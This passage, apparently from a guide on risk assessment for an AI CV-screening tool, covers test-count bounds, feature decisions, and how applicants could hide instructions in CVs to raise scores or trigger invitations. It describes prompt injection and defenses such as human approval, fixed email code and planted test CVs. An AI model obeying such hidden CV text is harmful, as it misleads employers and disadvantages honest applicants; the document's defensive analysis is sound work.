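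The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the CVs the tool will receive. If the firm wrote 30 CVs and made ten slightly different versions of each, the versions of each CV might well pass or fail together, and the 300 tests would provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The tests also provide less evidence about small groups. If only 30 of the 300 test CVs come from one region, a clean result limits the failure rate for that region to 9.5%. With 2,000 applicants a year from that region, that allows up to 190 failures a year.

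The firm can use the rule in reverse to plan its testing. If it receives *N* CVs a year and can tolerate *T* failures among them, it needs about 3*N* ÷ *T* tests with no failures. If it can tolerate 20 wrong scores, it needs 3,000 tests, which would take recruiters 300 hours. If it can tolerate only one, it needs 60,000 tests, three times the number of CVs it receives in a year, so an eight-person firm can't use testing to show that something will almost never happen.

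### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even 60,000 tests without a failure would not measure the risk from an applicant who sets out to cheat, because the bound applies to CVs drawn at random and a cheat chooses the wording deliberately. If last year's CVs contain no hidden instructions, a model that follows every hidden instruction could still pass every test.

The firm should still test known tricks. It could take 50 ways of hiding an instruction, insert each into a mediocre CV and see whether the score rises. If any of them works, the firm has found a weakness, but if all 50 fail, an applicant may still find another that works. The firm can't apply the rule of three here, because the 50 aren't a random sample of what people will try.

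Past rates of cheating are also a poor guide to future rates. If one applicant in 1,000 tries a hidden instruction this year, the firm will receive 20 such CVs. If one of them succeeds and the applicant posts the wording online, hundreds of applicants could use the same successful wording next year.

### Testing, restricting or dropping a feature

For each feature, the firm has to ask how many failures it could tolerate and whether an outsider could cause one deliberately. Testing is enough on its own only if failures are accidental and the firm could tolerate as many as the bound allows. Otherwise, something other than the model has to prevent the harm, either a fixed rule in ordinary code or a person's decision. If neither is practical, the firm should drop the feature.

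| Feature | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scores that recruiters use as advice | Keep, with tests and the check for a number |
| Automatic invitations | Restrict: a recruiter approves each one |
| Retrieval of other employers' past decisions | Drop if the scores are as accurate without it; otherwise restrict |
| Written reasons for each score (planned) | Restrict to passages copied from the CV |
| Automatic rejections (a client's request) | Don't build |

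The firm can keep the scores, because a wrong score does limited harm if the recruiter also reads the CV. Two hundred wrong scores a year would be about seven per client. The firm should tell clients this figure and, as suggested earlier, show recruiters a random sample of CVs from below the cut-off.

An invitation is different because an applicant can cause one by cheating, and the firm can't take back an email. If a quarter of applicants get an interview, the tool sends 5,000 invitations a year. One employee would have to approve about 20 every working day and would soon stop reading them. Each of the 30 clients would have about three a week to approve, so the client's recruiter should do it.

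The recruiter should see the CV as its author laid it out, beside the plain text the model received, because any hidden instruction will appear only in the plain text. If the recruiter turns an applicant down for cheating, the next person on the list should get the place.

The firm also needs to know whether recruiters actually check the CVs they approve. With a client's agreement, it could occasionally plant a fictitious CV containing hidden text, as companies do when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. If recruiters keep approving the planted CVs, the approval step isn't working, and the firm should suspend all invitations from the tool.

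When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify giving agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. The firm can apply the same ideas to its email code. The code should take the applicant's address from the application form and never from the model's answer, use a fixed text, and log every invitation.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) provides modest support for fixed limits of this kind, based on a single demonstration. Its method starts with the harm that could come to each asset, then judges how likely that harm is using attack trees, which work backwards from a harm through the steps an attacker would need. The paper applies this method to a personal AI agent and estimates that isolating the agent from the network and giving it only the permissions it needs would reduce the risk by limiting the damage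 a successful attack could do.

Retrieval can carry one applicant's hidden text into another's prompt, so the firm should run its 300 test CVs with and without the retrieved decisions. If the scores are about as close to the recruiters' either way, it should remove retrieval, which also simplifies two rows of its scope. If accuracy is noticeably lower without retrieval, the firm could retrieve only a few fields from each record, such as years of experience and the outcome, which are too short to hold instructions.

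Recruiters would like written reasons, but code can't check whether a paragraph is true, and hidden text could make the model write a glowing one. In a safer, narrower version, the model picks out three passages from the CV, and the code displays each one only if it appears there word for word. An applicant could still lie in the CV, but the model couldn't add false statements.

Automatic rejection is the clearest case for refusing. A wrong rejection causes the first loss directly, and nobody would find out because nobody would have read the CV. The only good safeguard is for a person to read each CV before the email goes out. At three minutes each, checking 15,000 rejections a year would take 750 hours, which is the work the client wanted to avoid.
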